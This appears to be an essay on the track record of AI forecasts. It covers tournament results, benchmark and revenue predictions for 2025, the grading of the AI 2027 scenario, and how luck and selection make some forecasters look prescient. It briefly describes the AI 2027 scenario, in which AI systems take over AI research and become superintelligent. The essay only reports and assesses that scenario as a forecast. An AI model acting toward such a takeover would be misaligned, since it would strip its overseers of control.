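| The score it reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

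Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. A confident forecast of Olympiad gold by 2025 would have been unusual in either group, but it would have been correct.

The experts did better than the superforecasters. The Olympiad result favours them by about 3.7 to 1 (8.6 to 2.3), and multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives odds of about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. But language models improved at mathematics, exams and reading together, so anyone who foresaw this would have done well on all four questions, and the four results may be little stronger evidence than one.

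On the climate technology questions, by contrast, progress was slower than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. A general belief in rapid technical progress would have made forecasts more accurate on the AI questions but less accurate on these. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance.

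The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If accuracy followed a bell curve, roughly one participant in six did at least as well as the median, some of them by luck. The institute's summary compares groups and doesn't track individual outliers across questions, so organisers can't tell from it whether the same people kept beating the median.

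Individuals also failed to beat a rule that extended existing trends, and there was no sign that the median forecast beat it either. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has reported that its combined forecasts on AI did beat simple baselines, though the site was analysing its own record.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the group's median forecasts with the outcomes, which helps show whether an outlier would have done better.

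On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. The next table covers the four benchmarks that use percentages. The last two columns are for invented participants, an optimist who always forecast 10 points above the median and a pessimist who always forecast 10 points below.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | Optimist's error | Pessimist's error |
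| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 17.1 | 2.9 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 2.6 | 22.6 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 9.3 | 10.7 |
| Average | | | 10.1 | 9.8 | 16.6 |

The optimist beats the median on Cybench and OSWorld, loses on the other two benchmarks and finishes barely ahead overall. Hearing only about the two wins would suggest that the optimist had foreseen something everyone else missed.

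Among the real participants, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to make bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but the two groups' forecasting scores didn't differ significantly. Epoch AI's reviewer was also an outlier. He or she wrote in May 2025 that the FrontierMath score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, but the median forecast was much closer to the actual score.

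The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Anyone who guessed between $16 billion and about $45 billion was closer than the median. Many participants had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew nearly fivefold. Participants could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

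The high outliers were wrong about public concern. Forecasters predicted what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%. A handful of people had forecast more than 5%, some because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

### The grades for *AI 2027*

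In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published a much bolder forecast, *AI 2027*, which describes in detail how AI systems could take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They have since stressed that 2027 was the year they thought most likely, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the first year of its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on measurable quantities at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, at which a development expected to take 12 months would take about 18. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

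The AI 2027 forecast for SWE-bench Verified did badly. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but by the forecasters' own count the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, still called the forecast remarkably close, which shows that people can disagree about the result even when a forecast gives a number and a date. It credited Claude Opus 4.1 with 80% and also accepted a score of 82% that another model reached in late September.

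The 65% also depends on averaging by category, which the authors did because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The mean over individual predictions was 75%.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise may be because they had dropped older predictions, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025. Dropping them is defensible, since an old miss is weak evidence about the current pace, but it makes the two grades hard to compare. They also admitted two clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which had apparently not happened, and a survey measure of public attention to AI had not risen. The AI Digest's forecasters had made much the same mistake about the public, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate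 how much everyone else does.

Three months later the same team thought that AI progress might be ahead of the scenario on one measure. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who predicted a doubling would therefore have been an outlier even among people known for expecting fast progress.

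It is too early to count this as a correct forecast. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published richer data within days and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

### How the sceptics did

The clearest resolved forecast from the sceptical side, the superforecasters' 2.3% probability of Olympiad gold, did badly. A prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 is harder to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews this and other predictions that one forecaster made in January. After AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, the forecaster decided that the journal prediction had failed, then looked again and found the case more ambiguous.

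The sceptics have a better argument about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's figures for the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. The slower growth counts against the fast forecasts, but a particular sceptic can be credited with predicting it only if they had written down a slower figure beforehand.

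### Remembering only the winners

In a 2021 blog post, Daniel Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he "got it all right", with some exceptions. For example, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

The forecasting record is impressive, but that is also why readers heard about it. Other people made forecasts in 2021 too, and bloggers rarely introduce a writer by mentioning a failed forecast.

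Some forecasts will prove right by luck alone. Suppose 100 people each pick a year from 2026 to 2045 at random for some AI milestone, and it arrives in 2035. Three of the twenty years are within a year of 2035, so on average 15 people will look prescient even though they were only guessing.

Now suppose that five of the 100 have real insight and come within a year half the time, while the other 95 still guess. The table shows how many people, on average, have come within a year on every milestone so far, assuming the milestones are unrelated and none falls at either end of the period.

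| Milestones so far | Guessers with a perfect record | Insightful people with a perfect record | Share with real insight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14.3 | 2.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 66% |

A contrarian celebrated for one correct forecast was probably lucky, but insight better explains three correct forecasts if the milestones were unrelated.

Kokotajlo's 2021 post contained many predictions, so luck is unlikely to explain all of its accuracy. It may not have been an outlier, though, because people who followed the field closely at the time may have expected much the same. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his forecasting because he published it after his earlier success was known. By his own team's count, he predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred but was right about much of what would happen.

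A workshop can avoid the selection problem by keeping every forecast, including those that later look foolish. Outlying forecasts are worth collecting because the median forecast was too low on Olympiad gold, hacking and revenue, and some people who forecast higher may have had reasons that the others could have used. But no camp was reliably better across questions, so the median is still the safer estimate until an outlier's reasons persuade people to change it.

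### Risks that haven't resolved

Nobody can yet score the most important disagreements about AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants in the 2022 tournament agreed significantly more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 series of essays that forecast AGI by 2027. It marks some smaller claims wrong, but lists AGI by 2027 as open and superintelligence as pending.

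The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on a tournament's resolved short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Ajeya Cotra of METR came third among the 421 forecasters for 2025, and in November 2026 she was among the most alarmed people whom Mother Jones quoted. Her record is a reason to listen to her, but accurate forecasters in the tournament were no more worried than inaccurate ones.

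The absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence too. Suppose that in late 2022 one person put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, with the same risk every year, and a sceptic put it at 0.12%. The worried person's forecast implied a 98.5% chance of no catastrophe in the first four years, and the sceptic's implied almost 100%. Four years without a catastrophe favour the sceptic by odds of only about 1.015 to 1. If the worried person expected the danger to begin in the 2030s, those years favour neither forecast.

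Some warnings have early deadlines but still can't be scored. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, recently saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. If neither has happened by May 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he gave no probability. An organiser who collects such a view should ask for a probability, and for a milder event that should happen first if the view is right.
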